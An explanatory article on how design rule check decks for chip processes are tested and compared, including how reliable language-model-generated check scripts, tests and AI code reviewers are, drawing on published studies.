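Drawing the layouts is slow. EEJournal suggests about five tests for its simple rule and points out that a deck may need a thousand times as many, for much more complex rules. Kim and colleagues spent two months on the SkyWater part of the Rule2DRC benchmark, including the scripts, even though half of the SkyWater rules have four layouts or fewer.

Drawing each layout once with variables in place of fixed dimensions can save time, because a program can then fill in the numbers for each rule or for a new process. Tantawy, Guindi and colleagues (2015), in *Parameterized test patterns methodology for layout design rule checking verification*, automated test creation in this way and reported that verification took 26% of the time that conventional methods needed. They estimated that verifying design rules takes 60% of the time needed to release a process's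 design files. If the saving applied to all of that work, the whole release would take 40 + 0.26 × 60 ≈ 56% of the original time. The real saving is probably smaller, because the automation covers only the tests for the rule deck. The figures don't show whether the new tests found more errors.

According to EEJournal, DRVerify took about a minute to create the tests for one rule, so 1,000 rules would take about 17 hours. Sage-DA said DRVerify could produce thousands of tests per rule. For example, a rule with seven dimensions, each tested below, at and above its limit, has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Many of these tests would find the same mistakes, and EEJournal reports that Sage-DA recommended starting with a few simple ones.

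### When the expected results come from the deck itself

Engineers also rerun tests whenever they change a deck, to check whether they have broken something. IHP's *DRC Testing* describes such a system for the institute's open deck. One script runs the current deck on a set of test layouts and stores the violations as "golden", or reference, results. A second script later reruns the deck and compares the new violations with the stored ones.

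The comparison produces one line per rule. The `viol_not_golden` column counts new violations, and `golden_not_viol` counts those that have disappeared. Two more columns show whether the rule appears in the tests and in the deck. In a sample run from June 2025, Act.a and Act.b, two rules for the layer that defines transistor areas, had zero for both counts, so they passed.

IHP calls a new violation a false positive and one that has disappeared a false negative. These names can be misleading, because the system compares the deck with an earlier run rather than with the manual. Suppose the deck's minimum Metal1 spacing is wrongly set to 0.16 µm instead of 0.18 µm, and a test layout has a gap of 0.17 µm:

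| Step | Limit in the deck | Does the deck flag the gap? | Stored result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer creates the reference results | 0.16 µm | No | No violation | None yet |
| The engineer runs the comparison | 0.16 µm | No | No violation | Passed |
| Someone corrects the limit and runs it again | 0.18 µm | Yes | No violation | False positive |

If a team asks a language model for a deck and then creates the reference results from that deck, the first comparison will pass whatever the deck contains. Even a check that never reports a violation would pass, because the reference and the test results would both show zero. If the team later corrects a fault in the deck, the corrected version will fail because its results no longer match the reference.

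IHP says that it creates reference results for rules it has implemented and verified. If that verification was sound, comparing later results with them can show whether an edit has broken a rule that used to work. This comparison would also have caught the largest fault in the open SkyWater deck, where a round of corrections switched off every check on the transistor layers, as long as the test layouts contained violations of those rules. All of those violations would have disappeared from the results at once. The same comparison would help a team that lets a language model edit a deck the team already trusts.

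A test script that GlobalFoundries (2022) published for its 180-nanometre process reads the expected results from the test layouts. Whoever draws a test marks each structure as a pass or a fail and labels it with the rule's name. The script counts a false positive if the deck flags a structure marked as a pass, and a false negative if the deck doesn't flag one marked as a fail. If the deck wrongly set the minimum gap at 0.16 µm, it would miss a 0.17 µm gap marked as a fail, and the script would count a false negative on the first run. A rule passes only if the tests include both kinds of structure and the deck gets all of them right. A rule with only one kind gets the status "Rule Not Tested".

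These markers are only as reliable as the reading of the manual they are based on. If the same engineer or language model misreads a rule and then writes both the check and its tests, the check will pass even though it is wrong. Someone who hasn't seen the script should therefore decide the expected results from the manual.

Kim and colleagues faced a similar problem with the 690 invented rules in Rule2DRC. After correcting a reference script, they removed any test whose expected result disagreed with it. Specialists had just reviewed the script, so the test was usually more likely to be wrong. But if a mistake in the script survived the review, this step would have deleted the tests that could have revealed it.

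## How can a missing rule or an untested condition be found?

Tests can't reveal a rule that is missing from both the deck and the tests, so engineers have to compare the deck with another source, and the best one to start with is a list of rules taken directly from the manual. Comparing the deck with a second deck can also reveal missing conditions, but many of the differences are harmless, and a new process may have no second deck.

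### How a deck with a missing rule passes every test

GlobalFoundries' test script collects rule names from the deck's output commands and from the labels in the test layouts, then merges them into one table. If a rule appears in only one of these places, the run fails. A rule missing from both has no row in the table, so the log can still end with "All testcases passed."

IHP's system seems to have the same blind spot. Its report has columns for whether a rule is in the tests (`in_tests`) and in the deck (`in_rule_deck`), but its reference results come from the deck, so there is no reference result to check against for a rule that nobody implemented.

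Alam, Li and colleagues note in *DRDebug* that such tests "can only help for known rules". A language model that writes both the deck and the tests may miss the same rules in the manual both times.

### Matching the manual to the deck

IBM solved this by adding the manual to the comparison. *Method for comprehensively verifying design rule checking runsets*, a patent that extends the company's SHAPEDIFF program, starts with a table of every rule's number, description and values. Engineers use this table to create about 90% of the test layouts and the deck's code, and write the more complicated parts by hand. SHAPEDIFF then lists every rule with three columns showing whether it is in the table, the deck and the tests, and a blank in any column indicates a problem.

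The example below uses five rules from a 0.18 µm process, quoted by Agrawal, Ray and Rai Dastidar (2007), in *Method of measuring test coverage of backend verification runsets*. Suppose that a language model left out rule 10.015 when it wrote the deck and the tests. (An n-well is a region of the silicon that holds one of the two main types of transistor.)

| Rule | Requirement | In the manual | In the deck | In the tests |
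| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.010 | An n-well is at least 3.0 µm wide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10.015 | An n-well not connected to the supply voltage is at least 6.0 µm wide | Yes | **No** | **No** |
| 37.030 | The layer GOX extends more than 5.0 µm past the layer HNWELL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 84.170 | No via of a certain level lies under a capacitor's top plate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 130.00 | Top metal extends more than 3.7 µm past openings in the chip's protective coating | Yes | Yes | Yes |

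A script that compared only the deck and the tests would list four rules as passed. An unconnected n-well 4 µm wide would still go undetected, because it satisfies rule 10.010 and nothing checks rule 10.015.

The method depends on the list being complete. If an engineer skips 10.015 when copying rules from the manual, it will be missing from all three columns. One precaution is to make the list twice, by different means. Manuals usually number their rules, so a short program can search the text for anything that looks like a rule number, and an engineer can compare the results with the list. Both methods could still miss a requirement that appears only in a drawing or an unnumbered note.

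Matching names also doesn't show what a check does. For example, the pad check described earlier would keep its name even without its second line. GlobalFoundries' script counts any line of the deck that contains `.output`, even if the line is commented out. Running the deck on a layout that breaks the rule would reveal a disabled check that the `in_rule_deck` column misses.

An engineer can reduce this problem by giving each condition its own row in the list. The pad rule would have one row for the 0.850 µm margin and another for any part of the pad outside M4. Each row would need a line of code and a test layout that fails if the condition is missing. This makes the list longer, but an omitted condition then leaves a visible blank.

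### Measuring which parts of the deck the tests use

Even if a check is in the deck, the tests may never run it. Foundries often offer the same process with different numbers of metal layers, and switches in the deck select the checks for each version. IBM's engineers therefore grouped their tests by version and ran each group separately. A rule can also run on a layer with no shapes. Agrawal and colleagues reproduce a report in which a width check on an empty layer finds "0 width violations", which looks like a pass if the reader overlooks the line above it.

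Agrawal and colleagues, who worked at National Semiconductor, describe a tool that looks for both problems. It reads the deck to list every check and the switch settings it needs. It then reads the engine's reports from all the test runs and traces each check back through the computed layers to the layers that the designer drew. Finally, it puts each check into one of four categories:

| Category | Meaning | What the engineer should do |
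| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | The check never ran | Run a test with different switch settings |
| Uncovered | All the drawn layers behind one of the check's inputs were empty | Draw a layout that contains those layers |
| Partially covered | Some of the layers behind the check had shapes, but others were empty | Draw a layout that fills the remaining layers |
| Covered | Every layer behind the check had shapes | Nothing more, by this measure |

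In the sample reports, rule 130.00 was dropped because at least one of two switches had the wrong setting. Rule 37.030 was not covered because no test contained either of its layers.

A tool like this would probably have exposed the fault in the open SkyWater deck that disabled at least 19 copper checks. An engineer who only matched rule names would count those checks as present. A coverage report would list them as dropped, with an instruction to select copper wiring. If the checks were still dropped after the engineer selected it, the condition that controls them would have to be wrong.

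*DRC code coverage test a novel QA methodology* (Alimam, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) compares the deck with the test layouts line by line, because ordinary tests look only at a rule's final output and can miss defects in the steps that lead to it. For example, if no test layout has a wire more than 3 µm wide, the wide-wire check discussed earlier reports no violations whether its spacing limit is right or wrong. Looking at each line would show that the wide-wire layer was always empty.

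A rule deck can have full coverage and still contain serious mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues count a check as covered if its layers contain shapes, whatever the result. If rule 10.010 had a limit of 0.3 µm instead of 3.0 µm, a test with one ordinary n-well could cover it without revealing the error. The pad check could also reach full coverage without its second line, because a coverage tool cannot detect that a line is missing.

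Omitting a check can raise a deck's test coverage. If the tests cover four of a deck's five checks, coverage is 80%. Deleting the untested check raises it to 100%. A team that asks a language model to increase coverage should therefore confirm that the number of checks hasn't fallen.

### Comparing the deck with an older one

Engineers can look for missing rules by comparing the new deck with another one. Foundries often derive a new process from an existing one, so most of the old rules should have a counterpart in the new deck. These counterparts are hard to find because programmers use different names, numbers and commands for the same rule. Alam and colleagues built DRDebug, which uses two methods to match the rules automatically.

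The first method compares the checks by their results. DRDebug fills a layout with random shapes, one in each cell of a grid with 30 columns and 10 rows. It builds each shape from a block of nine rectangles of varying sizes, some filled and some empty, to produce a range of widths, gaps and notches. It then runs both decks on ten such layouts and records which cells each rule flags. If two rules flag the same cells, they are probably the same rule.

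DRDebug compares cells instead of the exact positions of error markers because decks mark the same error differently. If two wires are too close, one deck may mark the gap and another the wires. When the two decks are for processes with different feature sizes, DRDebug also shrinks the layout by several factors before running the second deck, because a wire that is too narrow for a 65-nanometre process may be legal in a 40-nanometre one.

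To measure how similar two rules are, DRDebug gives each rule a list with a 1 for every cell it flags and a 0 for every other cell. If *v* and *w* are the lists for two rules, the distance between them is:

*d* = 1 − (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖)

The distance is 0 if both rules flag exactly the same cells and 1 if they have no flagged cells in common. Alam and colleagues counted two rules as a match if the distance was below 0.05. Suppose the old rule flags 100 cells and the new one flags only 91 of those. The distance is then 1 − 91/√(100 × 91) ≈ 0.046, so the rules match even though the new one misses nine violations. DRDebug compresses the lists with a small neural network before comparing them, so its distances would differ somewhat. A match still means only that the two rules are similar, so the new one could have a slightly wrong limit.

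The second method compares the text of the checks. DRDebug counts the commands, layer names and values in each check, treating an abbreviation such as `EXT` as the full command `EXTERNAL`, and looks for a check with similar counts in the other deck. This works for rules that the random layouts never break. These included all the density rules, because every grid cell contained a shape and no layout broke a density limit.

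Comparing the text also revealed a fault that no layout would have shown. In an early version of one deck, the checks read their limits from variables. The later version kept the variables, but programmers had typed the numbers directly into the checks. If an engineer later changed a variable to update a limit, the check would still use the old number.

Alam and colleagues tried DRDebug on three pairs of commercial decks, with 800 to 1,200 rules from each. They decided by hand which rules really corresponded, and an expert spot-checked their decisions. A missed match is a rule that has a counterpart in the other deck that DRDebug didn't find:

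| Decks compared | Correct matches, metal and via rules | Correct matches, other rules | Missed matches, metal and via rules | Missed matches, other rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early and mature versions for one 180-nanometre process | 88% | 82% | 6% | 15% |
| Two different 180-nanometre decks | 88% | 83% | 5% | 13% |
| A 65-nanometre deck and a 40-nanometre deck | 77% | 58% | 21% | 36% |

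The paper's headline figure of more than 80% therefore applies to decks with the same feature size. Results were much worse when the feature size changed, which is when a foundry would most need help writing a deck.

### What an unmatched rule means

An old rule with no match in the new deck is a reason to check the manual. The rule may be missing from the new deck, DRDebug may have failed to match it to its counterpart, or the new process may not need it.

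Harmless unmatched rules can easily outnumber real omissions. Suppose an old deck has 1,000 rules outside the metal and via layers, and the new deck omits five that it should have kept. If DRDebug fails to match 13% of the other 995, as it did for the two 180-nanometre decks, that adds about 129 harmless cases. Only five of the 134 unmatched rules, or about one in 27, are real omissions. The comparison is still useful, because an engineer has to look up 134 rules instead of 1,000.

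If the new deck lacks one spacing rule but has another that flags similar places, DRDebug may match the old rule to the wrong one and hide the omission. In the comparison between 65 and 40 nanometres, all the wrong matches that random layouts produced on metal layers involved spacing rules that depend on how far two wires run side by side. Decks often have several such rules for different widths and lengths, and a language model could easily leave one out.

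Using random layouts and the 0.05 threshold on the two 180-nanometre decks, Alam and colleagues correctly left unmatched every metal and via rule that existed in only one deck. On the other layers, the threshold reduced wrong matches from about 16% of rules to less than 2.5%, but it also rejected about 2% of the correct matches. The differences between these decks were natural, though, and Alam and colleagues did not test how many accidental omissions the method would find in a generated deck.

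### Running the same layouts through two decks

If a trusted deck exists for the same process, engineers can run both decks on the same layouts and look for places that only one deck flags, without matching the rules first. A violation that only the trusted deck reports suggests that the new deck lacks a rule or condition, or has a limit that is too low. If only the new deck reports a violation, it is probably a false alarm, though the trusted deck could be wrong.

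Comparing the two results files directly doesn't work well, according to Peng (2015), in *Rule Deck Comparison Doesn't Have to be Difficult*. Checking engines can list the same violations in a different order on each run. If a block appears many times on a chip, the engine may report an error in it only once and choose a different copy the next time. Peng, who worked for a company that sells checking software, recommends three steps:

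1. Convert each results file into a layout, with one layer for each check and one shape for each violation.
2. Copy the violations in a repeated block to every place where that block appears.
3. Compare the two layouts, layer by layer, and display the differences on top of the original design.

Peng advises against changing the foundry's deck to make its output easier to compare, because doing so could alter what it checks. The conversion and comparison often take only minutes, but running both decks takes much longer. If a language model chose different rule names, someone also has to match the checks in the two decks before the third step.

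The comparison can find only errors that the layouts expose. Suppose the new deck has IHP's basic Metal1 spacing limit of 0.18 µm but omits the 0.22 µm limit for wide wires. Two wires will expose this omission only if at least one is wide enough, they run side by side for long enough, and the gap between them is from 0.180 to 0.215 µm.

If a program picks gaps at random in 5-nanometre steps up to 1 µm, 8 of the 200 possible values are in this range. If half of the pairs have a wide enough wire and half of those run side by side for long enough, one pair in 100 will expose the omission. The layout would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one such pair, and a computer can draw that many almost instantly. The main advantage over layouts drawn by hand for each known rule is that the engineer doesn't need to know in advance which condition is missing.

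Purely random shapes are less useful for testing rules that depend on how a circuit works. DRDebug's layouts never broke five spacing rules for wires at different voltages, because the shapes had no voltages. Rule 10.015, which concerns n-wells not connected to the supply, may be hard to test for a similar reason. Siemens' *Synthetic layout generation empowers DRM and DRC code qualification flows* therefore recommends a mixture of unusual patterns and layouts that resemble real products. Siemens sells a program that generates both, but DRDebug's results are consistent with the company's argument that no single testing method is enough.

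Real designs that have already passed the foundry's checks contain few or no violations, so a deck that omits a rule will usually give the same empty report on them as the trusted deck. These designs are good for finding false alarms, but to find missed violations, an engineer would have to add errors to them deliberately or use earlier drafts that still contain some.

### When no reference deck exists

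A generated deck often can't be compared with a finished one when the comparison would help most, because a foundry developing a new process has no finished deck. A foundry that already has one has less reason to generate another, unless it wants a faster version or one for a different checking engine.

One option is to test the deck on program-generated layouts whose correct result is known from how they were built. *Robust qualification flows for DRC decks using high coverage synthetic layout generation* (Abdelmeged, Balagowni and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that generates random layouts from construction rules that the user supplies. It can produce clean layouts, on which the deck should report nothing, and layouts with deliberate violations, which the deck should flag. Abdelmeged and colleagues report that the layouts included difficult conditions that people often miss when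 they draw tests by hand.

This method relies on the construction rules instead of a reference deck, and those rules can also be incomplete. If only the construction rules omit IHP's wide-wire rule, the deck will flag some supposedly clean layouts, and an engineer who investigates will find the omission. If only the deck omits the rule, the deliberate violations should expose the omission. If both omit it, the layouts may contain illegal gaps, but nobody will expect a violation and the deck won't report one.

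Another option is to write the deck twice and compare the results. Suppose each version omits ten of 1,000 rules. If the omissions are independent, the expected number missing from both is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the comparison has a good chance of revealing all of them. If half of each version's omissions are the same because both writers had trouble with the same passages, five rules will be missing from both, and the comparison won't reveal them. Two decks from the same language model are more likely to share omissions, so they are a weaker check than one from a model and one from an engineer who hasn't seen the model's version.

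A deck for an older process can also help, as in DRDebug's comparison between 65 and 40 nanometres. But it has no counterpart for a rule introduced with the newer process, such as a restriction on a layer the old process didn't have. For those rules, the manual is the only written source to compare with.

### Can anyone prove that two scripts are equivalent?

There seems to be no published method for proving two full rule decks equivalent, meaning that they would flag the same violations on every possible layout. Testing every layout is infeasible. Even a 1 µm square on a 5-nanometre grid contains 40,000 small squares, each of which can be filled or empty, so a single layer has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. A proof would instead have to rely on exact definitions of the commands in both scripts.

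This looks feasible for one simple rule. An engineer could describe two rectangles by their coordinates and use a solver to find a position where two scripts give different results. For the two scripts for the high-voltage transistor rule described earlier, the solver should find a gap of exactly 0.550 µm, which only one of them flags. If the solver found no such position for a pair of scripts, they would be equivalent for two rectangles but could still differ on more complicated shapes.

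The closest published work compares a deck with the manual. Liu, Lee and Juang (2021), in *Method and system for determining equivalence of design rule manual data*, a patent application from the chip manufacturer TSMC, describe a program that breaks the manual's text and the deck's code into parts and looks for a counterpart to each. Their example is the rule "Vertical width of PP>=0.1 (Except SRM)", where PP and SRM are layers. One version of the program uses a table of equivalent terms:

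| Part of the rule | In the manual | In the deck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | PP | PP |
| Measurement | Vertical width | `INTernal (ANGLE == 0)`, the distance between horizontal edges of a shape |
| Comparison | At least | Less than |
| Value | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The manual and the deck use opposite comparisons because the manual states what a layout must do, while the deck checks for violations. The program matches "Except SRM" in the manual with `NOT INSIDE SRM` in the deck. If a script omitted that exception or changed 0.1 to 0.01, the program should detect the difference. It could do this without test layouts, which would make it a useful check on generated code.

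The example also shows how a comparison can lose details. The full check in the deck includes the option `ABUT<90`, which concerns edges that meet at a sharp angle, but Liu and colleagues leave it out of the simplified form they compare with the manual. The program could therefore accept two scripts that treat such corners differently. It is also unclear from the words "Except SRM" how to treat a shape that is partly inside SRM, but the code has to handle it one way or the other.

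Liu and colleagues also suggest training a machine-learning model to judge whether the two versions are equivalent. Such a model might handle irregular wording better, but its answer would be a prediction that could be wrong. Even the table of terms gives a proof only if every entry is correct, and one wrong entry would affect every rule that uses it.

Checking that a deck is equivalent to the manual would not reveal a condition that the manual leaves out, such as the unwritten restriction on metal near a cell's edge that Chang and colleagues discovered. Checking that two decks are equivalent to each other is weaker still, because they can be equivalent even if both omit the same rule.

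## Can AI write the tests and pick the right script?

AI can do this in part. Choosing among 20 tested scripts per rule raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on Rule2DRC from 32.5% to 63.8%. But a model that misreads a rule can write a faulty script and then a test that the script passes. Recent studies suggest that a second model often makes the same mistake, even if another company built it.

### Why write twenty scripts for one rule?

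Extra scripts take little server time. Kim and colleagues needed about 11 seconds per rule to generate 20 scripts, test them and choose one. For 72.1% of rules, at least one of the 20 was correct.

For 27.9% of rules, all 20 scripts were wrong, so even perfect selection would have failed. This share is high because the model gets some rules right on most attempts and others on none. If every attempt at every rule had the same 32.5% chance of success, only about 0.04% of rules would have no correct script among the 20.

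For the other rules, the problem is recognising the correct script without a reference deck. When asked to read the scripts and pick the best one, the model chose a correct script for only 37.6% of rules, and 47.5% of its picks crashed. A single attempt crashes about as often (48.5%), so the model could hardly tell from the code alone which scripts would run.

### How SplitTester chooses

Kim and colleagues' selection method, SplitTester, runs the scripts on layouts that the model draws. One model writes the scripts, writes the tests and judges the finalists:

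1. The model reads the rule and writes eight test layouts, each with an expected result: violation or no violation.
2. The checking engine runs every script on every layout. A script's score is the share of layouts on which its result matches the expected one.
3. SplitTester puts scripts that gave the same results on every layout into one group.
4. Among groups with at least two scripts, it picks the one with the highest score multiplied by size. The model sees up to three scripts from that group and writes a new layout meant to make them disagree.
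5. The engine runs all the scripts on the new layout, and SplitTester updates the scores and groups. It then returns to step 4, unless the new layout failed to split the group, every script is in a group of its own, or it has added eight layouts.
6. The model compares the three scripts with the highest scores. It sees the layouts on which they disagree and what each script reported, and names a winner.

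Scripts in the same group may still differ in ways that no layout has exposed yet. A large, high-scoring group is therefore a good target for the next test, because it probably contains a correct script and some faulty ones.

Suppose a model has written five scripts for the pad rule, with its minimum M4 margin of 0.850 µm. To keep the example short, it starts with two layouts instead of eight. Layout A has a margin of 0.500 µm and should fail, and layout B has a margin of 2.000 µm and should pass. The table also includes the three layouts that SplitTester adds later:

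| Script | A: thin margin | B: wide margin | C: pad entirely outside M4 | D: pad partly outside M4 | E: margin of 0.900 µm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct result | Violation | None | Violation | Violation | None | |
| 1. Correct | Violation | None | Violation | Violation | None | 5/5 |
| 2. Flags outside pads only if they are entirely outside | Violation | None | Violation | **None** | None | 4/5 |
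| 3. Checks only the margin | Violation | None | **None** | **None** | None | 3/5 |
| 4. Same as script 3, in different words | Violation | None | **None** | **None** | None | 3/5 |
| 5. Has a limit of 0.085 µm | **None** | None | Violation | Violation | None | 4/5 |

After layouts A and B, scripts 1 to 4 form one group with a perfect score. The model writes layout C, which separates scripts 1 and 2 from scripts 3 and 4. Scripts 1 and 2 now score higher, so the model writes layout D, which separates them. Only scripts 3 and 4 remain together. They do the same thing, so layout E fails to separate them and SplitTester stops. The finalists are scripts 1, 2 and 5, and the model judges them on layouts A and D, where they disagree.

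Now suppose the model wrongly treats the rule as covering only the margin, and predicts no violation on layout C. Scripts 3 and 4 then have a perfect score, so SplitTester tries to split them next, fails, and stops without requesting layout D. The finalists are scripts 3 and 4 plus either script 1 or script 2, which are tied. The correct script, script 1, is eliminated if script 2 takes third place. Otherwise the final judge could still choose it, but the judge is the same model that got the rule wrong.

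### How much the testing helps

These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B with 20 scripts per rule:

| How the script was chosen | Layouts per rule | Correct | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reads the scripts but runs nothing | 0 | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Best score on ordinary tests | 8 | 59.4% | 4.2% |
| Best score on ordinary tests | 16 | 57.9% | 4.2% |
| S\*, which writes extra tests for scripts that already disagree | Up to 16 | 59.3% | 4.2% |
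| CodeMonkey, which keeps three scripts and edits one layout until they disagree | Up to 16 | 62.7% | 4.2% |
| SplitTester | Up to 16 | 63.8% | 4.1% |
| Always choosing a correct script if there is one | Not applicable | 72.1% | 3.7% |

Most of the gain comes from running the scripts. Eight ordinary tests add almost 22 percentage points over reading alone, and SplitTester adds another four. SplitTester's 1.1-point lead over CodeMonkey could be chance, because each method's score varied by about a point between runs. The lead is clearer with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where SplitTester scores 44.4% and CodeMonkey 41.1%.

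Doubling the number of ordinary tests from 8 to 16 didn't help. The extra layouts probably exposed few new differences between the scripts, and they added more wrong expected results. SplitTester still reached 62.9% when limited to eight layouts in total, so the choice of layouts matters more than their number.

Kim and colleagues also removed parts of SplitTester one at a time, using 10 scripts per rule. The full method was correct for 58.0% of rules. This share fell to 55.5% without the final judge, 57.1% without the expected results, and 57.4% with only three scripts kept after the first tests. Only the first drop is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

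Expected results make surprisingly little difference. The version without them takes its finalists from the three largest groups, so it depends on the scripts' most common behaviour being right. That works if a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, but fails if the model keeps making the same one.

Asking the model to repair its chosen script had a smaller effect than readers might infer from the headline numbers. In a separate run, three rounds of revision raised the success rate from 62.3% to 63.4% and cut crashes from 4.2% to 2.7%. The silent error rate did not fall (33.5% before, 33.9% after), which makes sense because the model accepted a revision only if the script did better on the model's own tests.

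### When the expected results are wrong

Kim and colleagues ran the reference script on the layouts that each model had drawn and compared its results with the ones the model expected. Between 15.7% and 37.6% of the expected results were wrong:

| Model | Wrong expected results | Rules with a correct script among 20 | Rules for which SplitTester chose one | Share chosen when available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
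| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 72.1% | 63.8% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0% | 53.8% | 44.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.6% | 23.7% | 18.0% | 76% |

If errors were independent, GPT-OSS-120B would get all eight expected results right for only about a quarter of rules, so a correct script would usually fail at least one test. Scattered errors like these do limited damage because they rarely favour the same faulty script twice, but misreading the rule is worse because it can do so repeatedly.

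Models are also poor at catching their own wrong tests. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), one model judged official test cases with up to 90% accuracy, but when models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their errors were wrong cases they accepted as correct.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that AI models write worse tests after seeing faulty code. The researchers had five models write programs, kept the faulty ones whose faults were hardest to expose, and asked the same model to write tests. A test counted as a success if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written later in the same conversation as the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not close the gap.

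The tests written after seeing the code executed about as many lines of code as the others, and they often triggered the fault. The difference seems to lie in the tests' expected results, though Konstantinou and colleagues only suspect this and did not measure it directly. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted individual tests and found something similar. Only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one.

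SplitTester may suffer from this effect. The model writes its first eight tests from the rule, but it writes each later one with up to three of the scripts in view. The error rates in the table come from a set of eight tests per rule, so the later expected results could be wrong more often. A simple remedy would be to let the model draw the layout with the scripts in view, then ask for the expected result in a new conversation that contains only the rule and the layout. Nobody seems to have tried this on rule decks.

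### Do different models make different mistakes?

Voting among independently written programs is an old idea in safety engineering, and the main objection has long been that the programs may fail on the same inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed a first round of tests and then ran on a million inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

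Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. An agent could easily take the same sort of shortcut when coding a design rule about distances and corners.

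Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, as SplitTester's scripts do, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Rewording the request made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs such as boundary values, which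 matter most in a rule deck.

Better models don't necessarily solve this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

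A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what this means for a pair of reviewers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. They read these judgements from the models' internal activity, but written answers gave similar correlations overall. The claims were simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, so the values for rule checks may differ. If they were the same, and each reviewer accepted 10% of wrong checks, the results for 1,000 wrong checks would be:

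| Reviewers | Wrong checks that both accept |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 10 |
| Different families | 33 |
| Same family | 42 |
| Same family, but the second accepts only 5% of wrong checks | 29 |

In this example, a more accurate second reviewer helps more than one from a different family. The benefit of mixing families was even less reliable in the real data. Mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both reviewers accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

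### AI reviewers that reject too much

AI reviewers can catch most faults despite shared errors. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave models a specification and one hardware module at a time, which was either correct or had failed its reference tests. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises the results for twelve current models. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

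Suppose a deck has 1,000 checks, ten of them wrong. A reviewer with these error rates would flag nearly all of the wrong ones, along with 20 to 584 correct ones. An engineer could easily go through the shortest list, but with the longest might as well check the whole deck.

Older results were less favourable. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models overrated code by other models more often than code by people. When they accepted a faulty function, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they had missed wrong behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly asked for, the software equivalent of an omitted constraint. The newer models may be better, or the complete specification and the narrow question may have helped them.

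### Reviewers that believe a reassuring tool

An AI reviewer often receives reports from other tools along with the code, and may trust them too readily. The October 2026 study *Trusting the Tool* tested this on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, with a security hole in one version and the hole repaired in the other. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, produced notes about each function, and the researchers replaced some true notes with false ones. A false assurance reported that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm reported that an existing check was missing. Reading the function was enough to detect either kind. Eleven model configurations from four companies carried out a total of 16,572 audits.

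False assurances did more harm than false alarms. In one comparison, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The drop was 13 to 19 percentage points for four of seven other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy on repaired functions, and they raised deepseek-chat's from 67% to 79%. After an alarm, the model looked for the check and usually found it.

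The model could have refuted most of the false assurances if it had checked them. It disputed only 28% of them during its audits, compared with 80% of the false alarms. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Telling the model to be sceptical was unreliable, much as it was with Skitka's students. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% at first, but on new functions the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Checking each claim against the code in a separate request, then listing the refuted claims in an audit, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

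In chip design, the equivalent statements are ones such as "all eight tests passed" or "every rule is covered". An AI reviewer that is given these statements may look less closely at the checks they describe. SplitTester partly avoids this problem because its final judge sees what each script reported, not what the model had expected. However, the expected results still determine which three scripts reach the judge.

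### What makes a second check independent

Using a different model is the easiest change, and the measurements above suggest a modest and uncertain benefit. It helps most with mistakes that only one model makes, and little when most models misread the same passage in the manual.

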